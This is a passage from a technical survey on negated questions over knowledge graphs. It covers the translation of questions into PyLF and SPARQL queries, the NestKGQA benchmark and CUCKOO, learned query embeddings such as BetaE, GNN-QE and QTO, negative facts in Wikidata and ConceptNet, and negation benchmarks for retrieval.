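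DRAGON's developers report a gain of about 10 points on questions that involve several steps, negation, hedging or long contexts. They compared it with a RoBERTa model that had received the same additional training on text, which makes this a fairer test of the graph's contribution than most earlier ones. However, the 10-point figure combines all four kinds of question, and DRAGON also gained about 8 points over RoBERTa on commonsense tasks in general. The extra gain on the difficult questions is thus about two points, and negation is only one of the things that make them difficult. The results give much stronger support to the claim that a graph can make a language model better at commonsense questions than to the claim that it repairs the model's handling of "not".

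## The view that the question should be turned into a query and run on the graph

On this view, the language model should only translate the question into a logical form, and a database should then find the answer. A database program can remove Boeing's rockets from a list of rockets without any training, whereas a fused model has to learn from examples how "not" changes an answer, and there is little evidence that any has. The language model can still drop the "not" or attach it to the wrong phrase when translating. But once the "not" is in the right place in the query, it applies no matter how often texts mention Boeing and rockets together. A person can also read the query to check what the "not" applies to, which they can't do with attention weights.

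### From a question to a query

The question "Which rocket not made by Boeing has a mass below 2,320?" follows an example from Shim and colleagues. Here is a toy graph of four rockets. Saturn's maker and mass and Delta's maker come from that example, and the other entries are made up.

| Rocket | Maker | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| Saturn | Boeing | 3,030,000 |
| Delta | Lockheed Martin | 2,000 |
| Rocket X | Boeing, Lockheed Martin | 1,500 |
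| Rocket Y | none listed | 1,000 |

Shim and colleagues designed a notation for logical forms called PyLF, which looks like a short Python program. They chose Python because language models see a great deal of it in training. In PyLF, the question becomes roughly this:

```
a = START('Boeing')
a = JOIN('R_producing', a, neg=True)
b = START('2320')
b = CMP('<', 'mass', b)
answer = STOP(AND(a, b))
```

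START introduces an entity or a number, JOIN collects the entities that a relation links to it, CMP compares numbers, and AND keeps the members that two sets share. The prefix "R_" reverses a relation. The relation "producing" goes from a company to a rocket, so JOIN with "producing" and Saturn returns Saturn's maker, while JOIN with "R_producing" and Boeing returns Boeing's rockets.

PyLF adds the flag *neg* to the older functions it extends. When it is True, JOIN returns the entities of the right type that lack the link, in this case every rocket that Boeing doesn't make. According to Shim and colleagues, the only existing notations that could express negation were hard to read, which limited their use.

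A program then converts the logical form into SPARQL, the standard query language for RDF graphs. Slightly simplified, the query is:

```
SELECT ?rocket WHERE {
  ?rocket type Rocket .
  ?rocket mass ?m .
  FILTER (?m < 2320)
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?rocket maker Boeing }
}
```

Words with a question mark are variables. The database first finds every rocket with a listed mass, which gives all four. The first filter removes Saturn. For each of the other three, the second filter looks for a triple that names Boeing as the maker. It finds one for Rocket X and removes that rocket, leaving Delta and Rocket Y as the answer. Rocket Y is included only because the graph lists no maker for it, and the query treats missing facts as false (the closed-world assumption).

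### "Not" and "not equal"

SPARQL also has a "not equal" sign, and a question such as "Which Boeing rocket does not have a mass of 2,320?" needs only the filter FILTER (?m != 2320). Shim and colleagues report that the "not" questions in earlier datasets for graphs were of this kind.

Using the same sign for Boeing gives the wrong answer. Suppose a query looks up each rocket's makers and keeps those not equal to Boeing. Of the graph's four pairs of rocket and maker, two remain, Delta with Lockheed Martin and Rocket X with Lockheed Martin. After the mass filter, the answer is Delta and Rocket X. Rocket X is wrong because Boeing makes it too, and Rocket Y is missing because it has no maker to compare. The mistake would be easy to overlook in a graph where nearly every rocket has exactly one maker, since this query and the correct one would return nearly the same rockets.

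Negated comparisons have a trap of their own. If the graph stored Saturn's mass as the text "unknown", the condition ?m < 2320 would be neither true nor false for Saturn, and the database would record an error. *Multiset semantics in SPARQL, Relational Algebra and Datalog* (2026) shows that a negated filter leaves out the errors as well as the cases where the condition is true. With *P* for the results before filtering and *φ* for the condition,

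(P FILTER ¬φ) = (P EXCEPT (P FILTER φ)) EXCEPT (P FILTER Error(φ)).

Saturn would therefore be missing both from the rockets below 2,320 and from the rockets not below 2,320.

Logic programs require a similar choice. *PrologMCP* (2026) describes a way for language models to use the logic programming language Prolog, and one of its prompts defines two readings of "not". Suppose the given facts do not list Bob as energetic, but one rule implies that he is, and another makes anyone who is not energetic calm. Inside a rule, "not" refers only to the given facts, so Bob counts as calm. In the question "Is Bob not energetic?", it covers everything that follows from the facts and rules, so the answer is "false". Negation is exact under both readings, but the translator must use the right one.

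### A dataset of negated questions for graphs

To test whether systems can make this translation, Shim and colleagues built NestKGQA from two existing sets of questions about Freebase, a large general knowledge graph. They took every question with at least two conditions, 3,468 from GrailQA and 483 from GraphQ, and changed a positive condition in each one's logical form to a negative one. Four graduate students then wrote new questions for ten examples, and GPT-4o followed those examples to write the rest.

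The four students reviewed every question for natural wording, plausibility and correct conditions, rewrote some, and discarded those without an answer in the graph. Each question needed approval from at least two of them. The final dataset has 3,728 questions, of which 1,214 form the test set. One question asks for a unit of time outside the International System of Units that measures less than 10⁻¹⁵ seconds (Planck time). Another asks how many dog breeds with the temperament of the smooth fox terrier are not from Serbia (six).

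An entity that meets the original condition fails the negated one, so a simple negated question and its original version have no answers in common. A system that reads "not from Serbia" as "from Serbia" therefore scores zero, while one that ignores the condition returns both sets of answers and earns partial credit under F1.

### How CUCKOO writes a query

Shim and colleagues built the CUCKOO system around PyLF. It uses GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, without further training. The system first finds the 40 training questions most similar to the new one and puts them in the prompt with their logical forms. The model then lists each entity or number in the question with its role, such as a positive condition or a comparison, before it drafts the PyLF program. This list is meant to keep the model from leaving out a condition.

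The names in the draft are the model's guesses, and they have to be matched to the actual names in Freebase, such as the relation "spaceflight.rocket_manufacturer.rockets_manufactured". Earlier systems picked the entities and relations with the most similar names and tried every combination. CUCKOO uses the graph's *schema*, which records the types of entity that each relation can connect. It finds ten candidates for "Boeing", looks up their types, and considers only relations that the schema allows for those types. In the rocket example, this leaves one entity, two relations for the maker and two for the mass, which makes four queries. Trying every combination of ten candidates for each of the three names would take 1,000 queries.

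CUCKOO runs the queries in turn and accepts the first that returns a result. If none does, it prompts the model once for a new draft, giving it the old draft and examples of typical mistakes. The process can also be run six times, with the answer chosen by majority vote.

Accepting the first query that returns a result is riskier when a condition is negated, because a query with the wrong name is then less likely to return nothing. Suppose the system mistakes "Boeing" for a similarly named company that has never made a rocket. A query for that company's rockets returns nothing, so the system moves on to the next candidate. A query for rockets that the company did *not* make returns every rocket, a plausible list that the system accepts.

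The tests of CUCKOO's components fit this explanation. When Shim and colleagues replaced the schema step with trying every combination, F1 fell from 64.2 to 56.6 on GrailQA and from 26.2 to 16.3 on NestKGQA. They had expected this to raise the score, and they attribute the drop to wrong queries that still run. Writing a second draft after an empty result added 1.0 point on GrailQA but only 0.4 on NestKGQA. Listing the conditions first added 1.8 points on NestKGQA.

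### Results on negated questions

The table gives F1 on GraphQ, one of the two source datasets, and on NestKGQA. Developers fine-tuned the first three systems on questions paired with logical forms. The other three use GPT-3.5-turbo with examples in the prompt.

| System | GraphQ | NestKGQA |
|---|---|---|
| ArcaneQA (fine-tuned) | 31.8 | 7.8 |
| TIARA (fine-tuned) | 37.9 | 0.0 |
| SG-KBQA (fine-tuned) | 43.5 | 2.3 |
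| KB-BINDER, one draft | 26.7 | 3.7 |
| KB-BINDER, six drafts | 32.7 | 4.6 |
| KB-Coder, one draft | 30.0 | 21.7 |
| KB-Coder, six drafts | 35.8 | 24.4 |
| CUCKOO, one draft | 36.7 | 20.3 |
| CUCKOO, six drafts | 40.8 | 26.2 |

Shim and colleagues also tested six language models on the questions without the graph. They scored the answers by exact match, so the figures below are not directly comparable with the F1 scores above.

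| Model | NestKGQA, direct answer | NestKGQA, step by step | GrailQA, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.1% | 20.3% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.0% | 12.8% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.7% | 11.8% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 8.3% | 10.2% | 20.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.4% | 7.7% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 3.0% | 4.5% | 12.5% |

GPT-3.5-turbo gives the fairest comparison because CUCKOO uses the same model. It scored 7.7% exact match from memory, and CUCKOO, using the graph, scored an F1 of 26.2. Exact match cannot exceed F1, so part of the difference comes from using different measures. On the question about units of time, CUCKOO answered correctly, while both OpenAI models answered "femtosecond". That answer fails both conditions, because a femtosecond belongs to the International System and lasts exactly 10⁻¹⁵ seconds.

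### What the scores measure

The fine-tuned systems scored low mainly because they lacked a way to write "not". They generate logical forms in older notations, which Shim and colleagues describe as hardly suited to negation. A system that cannot write the negated condition will get the query wrong even if it understands the question. TIARA's score of 0.0 is what we would expect if it wrote every negated condition as a positive one. We can infer little from these scores about how a fine-tuned system would do with a suitable notation and negated training examples.

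KB-Coder's result is harder to interpret. Its functions, which PyLF extends, had no flag for negation, yet KB-Coder came within 1.8 points of CUCKOO and was 1.4 points ahead when each produced a single draft. Partial credit may explain some of this. For the question about units, KB-Coder ignored the negated condition and returned zeptosecond, attosecond, yoctosecond and Planck time. One of the four is right, which gives a precision of 0.25, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.4. A system could get many such scores without handling negation at all. Exact-match scores would have made this visible, but Shim and colleagues report only F1 for these systems on NestKGQA.

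CUCKOO's lead of 1.8 points equals about 22 fully correct answers out of 1,214. The test set is roughly ten times the size of the negated subsets of CommonsenseQA, but CUCKOO samples its drafts with considerable randomness, and its ranking against KB-Coder changes with the number of drafts. The evidence that CUCKOO is better at negation in particular is therefore weak. CUCKOO is also slower, taking 38 seconds per question against 24.

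NestKGQA questions are difficult for reasons besides negation. Each has at least two conditions, and many require several steps through the graph, whereas GrailQA also contains simpler questions. CUCKOO's drop from 64.2 on GrailQA to 26.2 on NestKGQA therefore combines the effects of negation and longer queries. Every NestKGQA question has an original version without the negation, so the researchers could have separated these effects by scoring the systems on both versions, but they report no such comparison. Their GrailQA results suggest that the number of conditions does not fully explain the drop, because CUCKOO kept its advantage over KB-Coder as conditions were added.

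When models answer without a graph, exact-match scoring is also a harsh test of memory, because a model gets credit only if it reproduces the answer Freebase would give, which may be a long list. Writing out the reasoning added at most 2.3 points, perhaps because a model that doesn't know the facts gains little from reasoning about them.

Shim and colleagues found that 54% of CUCKOO's errors on GrailQA came from drafts with the wrong sequence of functions, 26% from the wrong entity and 20% from the wrong relation or class. Almost half of the errors were therefore in names, which a graph system can get wrong in any question. Shim and colleagues did not classify the errors on NestKGQA, so we don't know how often CUCKOO left out the *neg* flag or attached it to the wrong condition. The case for querying the graph depends heavily on that number, since translation is supposed to be the only step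 at which the "not" can be mishandled.

GPT-3.5-turbo is also several generations old. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made no mistakes on the small sets of rules with "not" that Bao and colleagues gave them, so current models would probably write the negation correctly far more often than CUCKOO's model did. They would still have to match the names in their queries to those in the graph. There seem to be no tests of this task with the leading models of 2026. *ROG* (2026) combines a language model with a graph and reports results on negated queries, but it uses the older ChatGLM, and its questions are already in logical form.

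### Negation as an operation on learned distributions

A database query finds only what the graph contains, but another line of research trains neural networks to answer logical queries even when some facts are missing. In *Beta Embeddings for Multi-Hop Logical Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs*, Ren and Leskovec (2020) introduced BetaE, the first such system to handle negation. Their example is a query for the presidents of European countries that have never held the World Cup.

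Earlier systems represented a set of entities as a region of space, such as a box with the members inside. This doesn't work for negation, because everything outside a box is not itself a box. BetaE instead represents each entity and each set by Beta distributions. A Beta distribution spreads probability over the numbers between 0 and 1, and two positive parameters determine its shape:

p(x) = x^(α−1) · (1 − x)^(β−1) / B(α, β),

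where B(α, β) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. To negate a set, BetaE replaces both parameters by their reciprocals:

N(α, β) = (1/α, 1/β).

Parameters above 1 produce a hump in the middle, and parameters below 1 produce a dip there with high ends, so negation turns a likely region into an unlikely one. Negating twice restores the original, as in logic.

Suppose the set of countries that have held the World Cup has the invented parameters (2, 4). Its complement then has the parameters (1/2, 1/4). The table gives the density p(x) of each at three points.

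| x | Has held it (2, 4) | Has not held it (1/2, 1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 2.11 | 0.47 |
| 0.95 | 0.002 | 1.85 |

The hump at 0.25 becomes a dip, and the almost empty region near 0.95 becomes a likely one.

BetaE combines two conditions by averaging their parameters, using weights that a small network computes. If European countries have the parameters (6, 2) and the weights are equal, then European countries that have held the World Cup get (4, 3), a distribution that peaks at 0.6. Those that have not get (3.25, 1.125), which peaks near 0.95. Another network, trained for the relation "president", converts the result into a distribution for presidents. BetaE then ranks all entities by the KL divergence between their distributions and the query's. In practice, each entity has many pairs of parameters, and training sets them so that queries are close to their answers.

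The operator only approximates "not". At 0.05 in the table, the two densities are almost equal, so a country whose distribution is concentrated there would fit both descriptions about equally well. In the extreme case, the flat distribution (1, 1) is its own complement, because taking reciprocals leaves its parameters unchanged. *Fuzzy Logic Based Logical Query Answering on Knowledge Graphs* (2021) makes the general objection that an entity that fits a query better should fit the negated query worse, which BetaE doesn't guarantee.

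### How well the learned systems do

Researchers score these systems by *mean reciprocal rank*. A correct answer scores 100% in first place, 50% in second and 10% in tenth, and these scores are averaged. Researchers count only answers that depend on at least one fact missing from the graph, so an ordinary database query would find none of them.

| Graph | All queries without negation | All queries with negation | Two positive conditions | Two conditions, one negated |
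|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | 41.6% | 11.8% | 55.8% | 14.3% |
| FB15k-237 | 20.9% | 5.4% | 28.8% | 5.1% |
| NELL995 | 24.6% | 5.9% | 37.6% | 5.1% |

FB15k and FB15k-237 come from Freebase, and NELL995 comes from a system that collects facts from the web. The last two columns show BetaE's scores on queries of the same shape, without and with one condition negated. Negating the condition cuts the score by a factor of four to seven. Ren and Leskovec point out that BetaE was trained on a tenth as many examples of each negated query type as of each positive type.

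Another difficulty is the size of the complement. *Neural-Symbolic Entangled Framework for Complex Query Answering* (2022) notes that negating a set leaves most of the graph's entities in the result, and suggests keeping only those of the same type as the entities in the original set. PyLF's negated JOIN applies a similar restriction.

Zhu, Galkin and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Symbolic Models for Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs*, avoid squeezing the complement into one shape. Their system, GNN-QE, gives every entity a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to belong to a set. A graph neural network produces the numbers for each relation, and the logical operations are plain arithmetic:

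NOT x = 1 − x,  x AND y = x · y.

Suppose the network gives Spain 0.9 and Portugal 0.2 for having held the World Cup, and gives both 1 for being in Europe. For European countries that have not held it, Spain gets 1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.1 and Portugal gets 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8. The answer will still be wrong if the network misses a relevant fact, but the negation adds no further error.

GNN-QE scored 10.2% on negated queries over FB15k-237 and 9.7% over NELL995, compared with 5.9% and 6.4% for the best earlier system in Zhu and colleagues' comparison. They report an average relative gain of 95.1% across three graphs. That average includes FB15k, which later researchers avoid because its test facts leak into the training data. On the other two graphs, the gain averages 62%.

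QTO, from *Answering Complex Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs via Query Computation Tree Optimization* (2022), has most of the best later results. It starts with a *link predictor*, a network trained to estimate whether a single triple is true. It stores the estimates for every pair of entities, then searches for the combination of entities that makes the whole query most likely to be true. It treats every fact already in the graph as certain, so it combines a database query with predictions of missing facts. Storing the estimates can take a lot of memory, since a complete table for FB15k-237, with 14,505 entities and 237 relations, would have about 50 billion entries. QTO also can't handle queries whose conditions form a loop.

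Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested seven systems on five kinds of negated query over two graphs in *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?* QTO came first or tied for first in nine of the ten cases. The table gives the scores on FB15k-237 and, for comparison, those reported by the developers of BetaE and GNN-QE. The last column covers queries for which every fact in the non-negated part is missing from the graph.

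| Query | BetaE | GNN-QE, developers' score | GNN-QE, later test | QTO | QTO, no known facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two conditions, one negated | 5.1% | 10.0% | 6.8% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Three conditions, one negated | 7.9% | 16.8% | 11.3% | 16.1% | 2.1% |
| A two-step path and a negated condition | 3.6% | 7.2% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 2.5% |
| A negated two-step path and a condition | 3.4% | 7.8% | 5.0% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
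| Two conditions, one negated, then another step | 7.4% | 9.3% | 5.2% | 7.9% | 1.6% |

The World Cup query belongs in the last row. GNN-QE did worse on all five kinds of negated query in the later test than in its developers' paper. Its scores on most queries without negation were identical, so the two tests probably treat negated queries differently.

The last column shows that even these modest scores are inflated. For 95.4% of the answers to queries with three conditions, the graph already contains some of the facts needed for the conditions that aren't negated, so a system can do well by predicting one missing fact. When the graph contains none of those facts, QTO's score falls from 16.1% to 2.1%. Gregucci and colleagues built harder versions of the tests that balance easy and difficult answers. On the harder version of FB15k-237, GNN-QE had the best score for queries with three conditions,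 one of them negated, at 6.5%, and QTO got 3.1%.

Better prediction of missing facts may help less with negated queries than with others. *One Model, Any Conjunctive Query* (2024) compares several link predictors inside one query system and finds that two of the stronger ones do clearly better on positive queries but have more trouble with some negated ones. It concludes that link predictors should put precision ahead of recall. This makes sense for negated conditions, where a falsely predicted fact removes a correct answer. For example, if the link predictor wrongly predicts that Portugal has held the World Cup, Portugal's president ranks lower among the answers.

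Training on negated queries does help. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a small extra layer that adapts a link predictor to logical queries. The layer's training data included two types of negated query, and scores on negated queries rose by 6.8% to 37.1% in relative terms.

All of these systems start from a finished logical query, so their scores don't cover the step of translating the question into that query, where a language model could lose the "not". Zhu and colleagues list a parser for ordinary language among their future work.

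## Whether a knowledge graph contains what a negated question needs

A query with the NOT in the right place still returns wrong answers if the graph lacks the facts needed to exclude them. Without the triple (Spain, capital, Madrid), a query on the toy graph of Spanish cities for those that are not the capital returns Madrid, Barcelona and Seville, the same list that a system that ignored the "not" would return.

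Most knowledge graphs store almost nothing but positive facts, so a system has to infer "not" from a missing triple. In an example from *From Metadata to Meaning* (2026), leaving out the triple (swan, has colour, white) doesn't establish that the swan is not white, because under the open-world assumption a missing fact may still be true. OWL, a standard language for defining the terms used in a graph, can express "this swan is not white", but only with unnamed helper nodes, and the statement is stored among the graph's definitions instead of its facts. Researchers are still proposing changes to the basic format. For example, *Three Types of Negation of Triple and its Elements* (2026) extends the triple so that it can carry a negation.

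### What missing facts do to the answers

If a knowledge graph is missing some of the true triples for a property, the answers to a positive question about that property leave out the candidates whose triples are missing. The answers to a negated question wrongly include those candidates, because in the graph they look the same as candidates without the property.

| Candidates that have the property | Positive question: found | Negated question: returned | Wrong among those returned | Share of negated answers that are right |
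|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 of 10 | 92 | 2 | 97.8% |
| 50 | 40 of 50 | 60 | 10 | 83.3% |
| 90 | 72 of 90 | 28 | 18 | 35.7% |

If a share *p* of the candidates has the property and the graph is missing a share *m* of those facts, the precision of the negated answer is

(1 − p) / (1 − p + m·p).

The same share of missing triples does far more damage to a negated query when the property is common. Arnaout, Razniewski and colleagues (2020) point out in *Negative Statements Considered Useful* that a query for people without an Oscar is 99.99% correct on Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph, because hardly anyone has one. But the United Nations has 193 member states, so a graph missing 20% of the membership triples would wrongly add about 39 members to a list of non-members that should contain only a few places, such as Vatican City.

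The negated questions people would want to ask tend to be about properties that nearly every member of a category has. "Which bird does not have wings?" is interesting because nearly all birds have them. For the same reason, if the graph doesn't record that a bird has wings, treating that gap as a "no" almost always produces a wrong answer.

Missing triples can also remove right answers to negated questions. The query about Spanish cities starts from the "located in" triples, so if a fifth of those were missing, it would lose about a fifth of the correct cities. For a premise question, losing right answers may be the only kind of damage. To work out what a round brush is if it is not used for hair, a system needs the positive fact that painters use round brushes. A stored statement that some brush is *not* used for hair would not help, since the question already supplies it.

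Benchmarks can hide wrong answers of this sort. Shim and colleagues use the closed-world assumption to define the answers in their set of negated questions, so the answer key treats any fact missing from the graph as false. A system is therefore marked correct for returning a rocket that Boeing did make if the graph doesn't list Boeing as its maker. *UAQFact* (2025), a benchmark of unanswerable questions built from Wikidata, has a similar weakness. For its time-based questions, the researchers pick a relation such as "spouse" and a date, and treat the question as unanswerable if the query returns nothing.

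Other researchers remove facts on purpose. In *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026), each triple needed for an answer has a 20% or 40% chance of being deleted, and systems then try to restore the deleted triples from Wikipedia. *MissDiag* (2026) finds that losing triples next to the answer does the most consistent harm, while losing those around the question's starting entity can make no difference or even help. For a negated question, we should expect the most harm from losing triples next to the *wrong* answers, such as the one that marks Madrid as a capital.

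### Negative facts that graphs already store

A graph could avoid the problem by storing negative facts, but it can't store them all. Razniewski and colleagues note that the set of true negative statements is close to infinite. For example, the physicist Stephen Hawking studied at four institutions, so a graph would need thousands of negative facts to cover the ones he didn't attend.

Wikidata lets editors record that an entity has no value for a relation. Angela Merkel, for example, has "no value" for "child". Arnaout and colleagues counted 135,000 such statements in August 2021, in a graph with around 100 million entries. The relations "country" and "follows" accounted for 53% of them. "Country" was marked this way almost entirely for geographic features in Antarctica, and "follows" was marked this way to record that a work is not a sequel. The 2023 survey by Razniewski and colleagues gives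 only 20,600 statements. Wikidata is growing, so the two figures may count different things.

| Where the negative facts are | How many | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Wikidata, "no value" | 135,000 or 20,600 | Empty lists, over half of them in two narrow areas |
| Wikidata, "different from" | 827,000 | Pairs of entities that are not the same thing |
| Wikidata, four other negative relations | 1,006 | Missing parts, qualities, effects and causes |
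| Wikidata, statements marked as deprecated | 20,400 | Outdated or false statements |
| ConceptNet, negative relations | Under 2% of the graph | Everyday concepts |
| Quasimodo, a graph of everyday knowledge | 351,000 | Everyday concepts |

Most of the fused models use ConceptNet. Its six main relations have negative counterparts, such as "not capable of", but Razniewski and colleagues describe many of the negative statements as uninformative, for instance that a tree cannot walk. Yasunaga and colleagues used a version with 2.5 million triples and 800,000 entities. If 2% of those triples were negative, there would be 50,000 negative statements.

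Arnaout and colleagues found that deleted facts are a poor source of negative ones when they sampled 1,000 statements that editors had removed from Wikidata. About 82% of the deletions came from rewording or reorganisation, and another 15% of the statements were back a year later. Only 3% were real negations, mostly uninteresting ones such as corrected birth dates.

A more compact method is to record that a list is complete. If the graph lists two children for Marie Curie and also records that she had two, that one number rules out everyone else in the graph as her child. The survey describes a system that predicts which lists are complete, using clues such as how well known the person is and whether the list has stopped changing. On ten relations from Wikidata and a similar graph, it reached F1 scores of 90% to 100% for all except "spouse". These results are encouraging for questions about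 birthplaces or nationality, but they cover only a selection of relations.

### Inferring which negative facts matter

Arnaout and colleagues built a much larger collection by comparing each entity with similar ones, its *peers*. To find what is notably untrue of a person, their program collects 30 people with the same occupation and counts how many of them share each fact. It then removes the facts the graph already lists for the person and ranks the rest.

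In their example, the entity is Brad Pitt and the peers are Russell Crowe, Tom Hanks and Denzel Washington. All three have won the Oscar for Best Actor and Pitt has not, so "did not win Best Actor" gets the top score of 1.0. Two of the three are US citizens, but Pitt is too, so the program drops that fact. Only Crowe has New Zealand citizenship in the example, so "is not a citizen of New Zealand" stays on the list with a score of 0.33.

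The researchers published 14 million negative statements about 600,000 entities, or about 23 each. A later website, Wikinegata, has more than 600 million about half a million entities. Crowd workers checked 1,000 statements about people, organisations and literary works and found 63% correct, 31% incorrect and 6% ambiguous. Using the partial completeness assumption as a filter (the graph must list *some* award for Pitt) raised accuracy from 57% to 84% on a sample of 200 statements about people. But the filter rules out statements such as "has never married", which require an empty list of spouses.

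Comparing people with their predecessors in a role, such as earlier winners of the same prize, gave even better results. Crowd workers judged 91% of the statements about people correct, compared with 81% for the ordinary method in the same test. Only 57% of statements with an added condition, such as "Einstein did not study at any US university", were correct. These conditional statements are the closest in form to a useful negated question, which usually combines two conditions.

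These statements also start from a missing triple, so the comparison with peers helps estimate which statements are worth making but adds little evidence that they are true. *Improving Knowledge Graph Embeddings through Contrastive Learning with Negative Statements* (2025) illustrates the method with the candidate statement that Barack Obama was not a lawyer, but Obama practised law in Chicago before his election to the Senate. Storing such a mistake is arguably worse than leaving a gap, because a system that reads the graph under the open-world assumption would treat the gap as unknown and the stored statement as fact. The study used 453,325 inferred negative statements to train a system that predicts missing triples. It tested the system on 1,251 positive statements, so the results don't measure how well it answers negated questions.

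Evidence from people can be more independent. A search query such as "Why didn't Stephen Hawking win the Nobel Prize in Physics?" shows that users already believe he didn't win. Wikipedia's edit history is another source. When an editor changes the discoverer of uranium from Marie Curie to Martin Heinrich Klaproth, the old sentence is likely a false statement that people believe. Both methods favour prominent subjects. The survey reports that mining newspapers and encyclopedias has produced little, because their negated sentences are rarely about such facts.

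For everyday concepts, the filter that worked for awards fails. Different phrases can describe the same fact, so a graph might record that a butterfly can "lie their eggs" but have no entry for "lay eggs". A program that treated the list as complete would conclude that butterflies can't lay eggs. UnCommonSense, a later system by Arnaout and others, checks whether a candidate for negation means the same as something already in the graph, and also uses a language model to check it. By comparing a gorilla with lions and zebras, for example, it produces the statement that a gorilla has no tail. For 200 concepts with two statements each, crowd workers judged 75% of its statements correct and 50% interesting. NegatER, which trains a language model to spot false statements, reached 74% and 29%. Negating everything absent from the graph gave 93% correct statements, but fewer than 7% were interesting,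 since even "Stephen Hawking's capital is not Paris" would count as correct.

Arnaout and colleagues also tested whether their collection of negative statements helps to answer questions, using 20 that they wrote themselves, such as "Actors without Oscars". Google's structured answers covered only two of them, and an academic system for querying graphs covered four. On five of the questions, they then compared a plain Wikidata query with a method that used their negative statements for the negated part. The plain query returned 250,000 results on average, including an obscure Latvian actor for the Oscar question. They considered 44% of its top answers relevant, compared with 72% for the other method (11 against 18 out of 25, if they judged five answers per question). Both methods returned mostly correct answers, so the gain was in relevance.

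### Why a search for birds without wings finds wings

Chat models usually receive graph facts as text, which adds a second kind of gap. Linders and Tomczak (2025), in *Knowledge Graph-extended Retrieval Augmented Generation for Question Answering*, describe the standard procedure. The system collects the triples around the entities named in the question, writes each as a short text, and runs the question and the triples through an embedding model, an encoder that turns a text into one vector. It then computes the similarity between the question *q* and each triple *t*, often as the cosine

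sim(q, t) = (q · t) / (‖q‖ ‖t‖),

and puts the *K* most similar triples into the prompt. Some selection is necessary. In one standard set of questions, 27% of the entities have more than 1,000 triples.

Embedding models give similar vectors to texts with similar words, so the vector for "Which birds do not have wings?" is close to the one for "Which birds have wings?", and the closest triples are ones like (sparrow, has part, wing). A correct answer is the moa, an extinct bird that had no wings. In a graph of positive facts, the only sign of this is that the moa has no "wing" triple, and a search can't retrieve a triple that doesn't exist.

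Retrieving only the top *K* triples also means that a triple missing from the prompt may still be in the graph. Suppose a graph has 50 birds, all with wings except the moa. If the system retrieves ten "wing" triples, one per bird, the model can rule out only those ten birds. It can't tell the other 39 winged birds from the moa. A database query avoids this problem because it checks every triple.

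Ignoring the "not" during the search does less harm when the question excludes a single answer. For "What is not the capital of Spain?", a search for the capital of Spain finds (Spain, capital, Madrid), the fact needed to exclude Madrid. But having "Madrid" in the prompt is a risk, since GPT-3's error rate on completing negated sentences rose sharply when the prompt stated the positive fact first.

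Linders and Tomczak report that KAPING, an earlier system of this type, did worse than the language model alone when its search found no relevant triples. Adding triples two steps away from the question's entity also lowered KAPING's accuracy. Linders and Tomczak's own system first splits a question into simpler ones, which improved accuracy on multi-step questions and slightly reduced it on single-step ones. In principle, splitting could help with negation, by asking for the birds and then for the birds with wings, but subtracting the second list from the first would still require both lists to be complete.

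### How search systems handle negation

Two benchmarks measure this stage separately from answering. *NevIR* (2023) uses pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, with two queries for each pair. A system gets credit only if it ranks the two documents correctly for both queries. A system that ignores the negation puts the same document first both times and scores zero, below the 25% for random ordering.

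van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the original tests and added newer systems. The table gives a selection of their results on the 1,380 test items.

| System | How it compares query and document | Both queries right |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Counts shared words | 2.0% |
| MPNet | Separate vectors | 8.1% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Separate vectors | 22.6% |
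| GritLM 7B | Separate vectors | 39.0% |
| MonoT5-3B | Reads each document with the query | 50.6% |
| Jina reranker v2 | Reads each document with the query | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Chat model ranks the documents | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o | Chat model ranks the documents | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | Reasoning model ranks the documents | 77.3% |

People score 100% on NevIR. Except for GritLM, every system tested that represents the query and the document as separate vectors scored below random ordering, because it mostly preferred the same document whatever the query. Linders and Tomczak's procedure compares questions with triples in this way. Models that read the query and the document together do better but need much more computation, so developers normally use them only to reorder a short list from a faster search, and they can't recover a fact that the first search missed. Every NevIR item includes a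 document that matches the negated query, whereas a graph of positive facts may contain no matching fact.

The negation in NevIR is often in the documents, whereas *ExcluIR* (2024) covers negation in the request itself, with 3,452 hand-checked queries such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" Each ExcluIR query counts separately, so guessing gives 50%. Even the version of MPNet that Truong and colleagues trained on several kinds of negation got only 73.1% of these queries right. An embedding model from the company Jina, trained on 50,000 examples involving negation, scored 57.4% in the same tests.

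Training on one of the two benchmarks, NevIR and ExcluIR, rarely helps with the other. Of the four models that van den Elsen and colleagues trained, only MonoT5-base, which reads the query and document together, improved on each benchmark after training on the other. Petcu and colleagues offer a likely reason. They sorted the items by kind of negation and found that about 82% of ExcluIR consists of exclusions such as "besides", while the 225 NevIR items they sorted mostly used "not", negative prefixes and suffixes, or words with a negative meaning. They classed 31 of the 225 as containing no negation.

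Training on NevIR can also make a model much worse at ordinary search. Petcu and colleagues trained a version of MPNet for 20 passes through the data. Its NevIR score rose from 12% after the first pass to 52%, but its mean reciprocal rank on ordinary web queries fell from 0.35 to 0.06. Van den Elsen and colleagues saw the same fall and noticed that the trained model had stopped matching names and returned documents about other famous people, so it would fail in a search for facts about one entity. When van den Elsen and colleagues chose the point in training with the best average of the two scores, the ordinary score rose from 0.06 to 0.20 and the NevIR score dropped by 1.2 points. Mistral 7B improved on both measures in Petcu and colleagues' tests, from 70% to 78% on NevIR and from 0.53 to 0.60 on ordinary queries.

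### Whether graph facts help a model to decline

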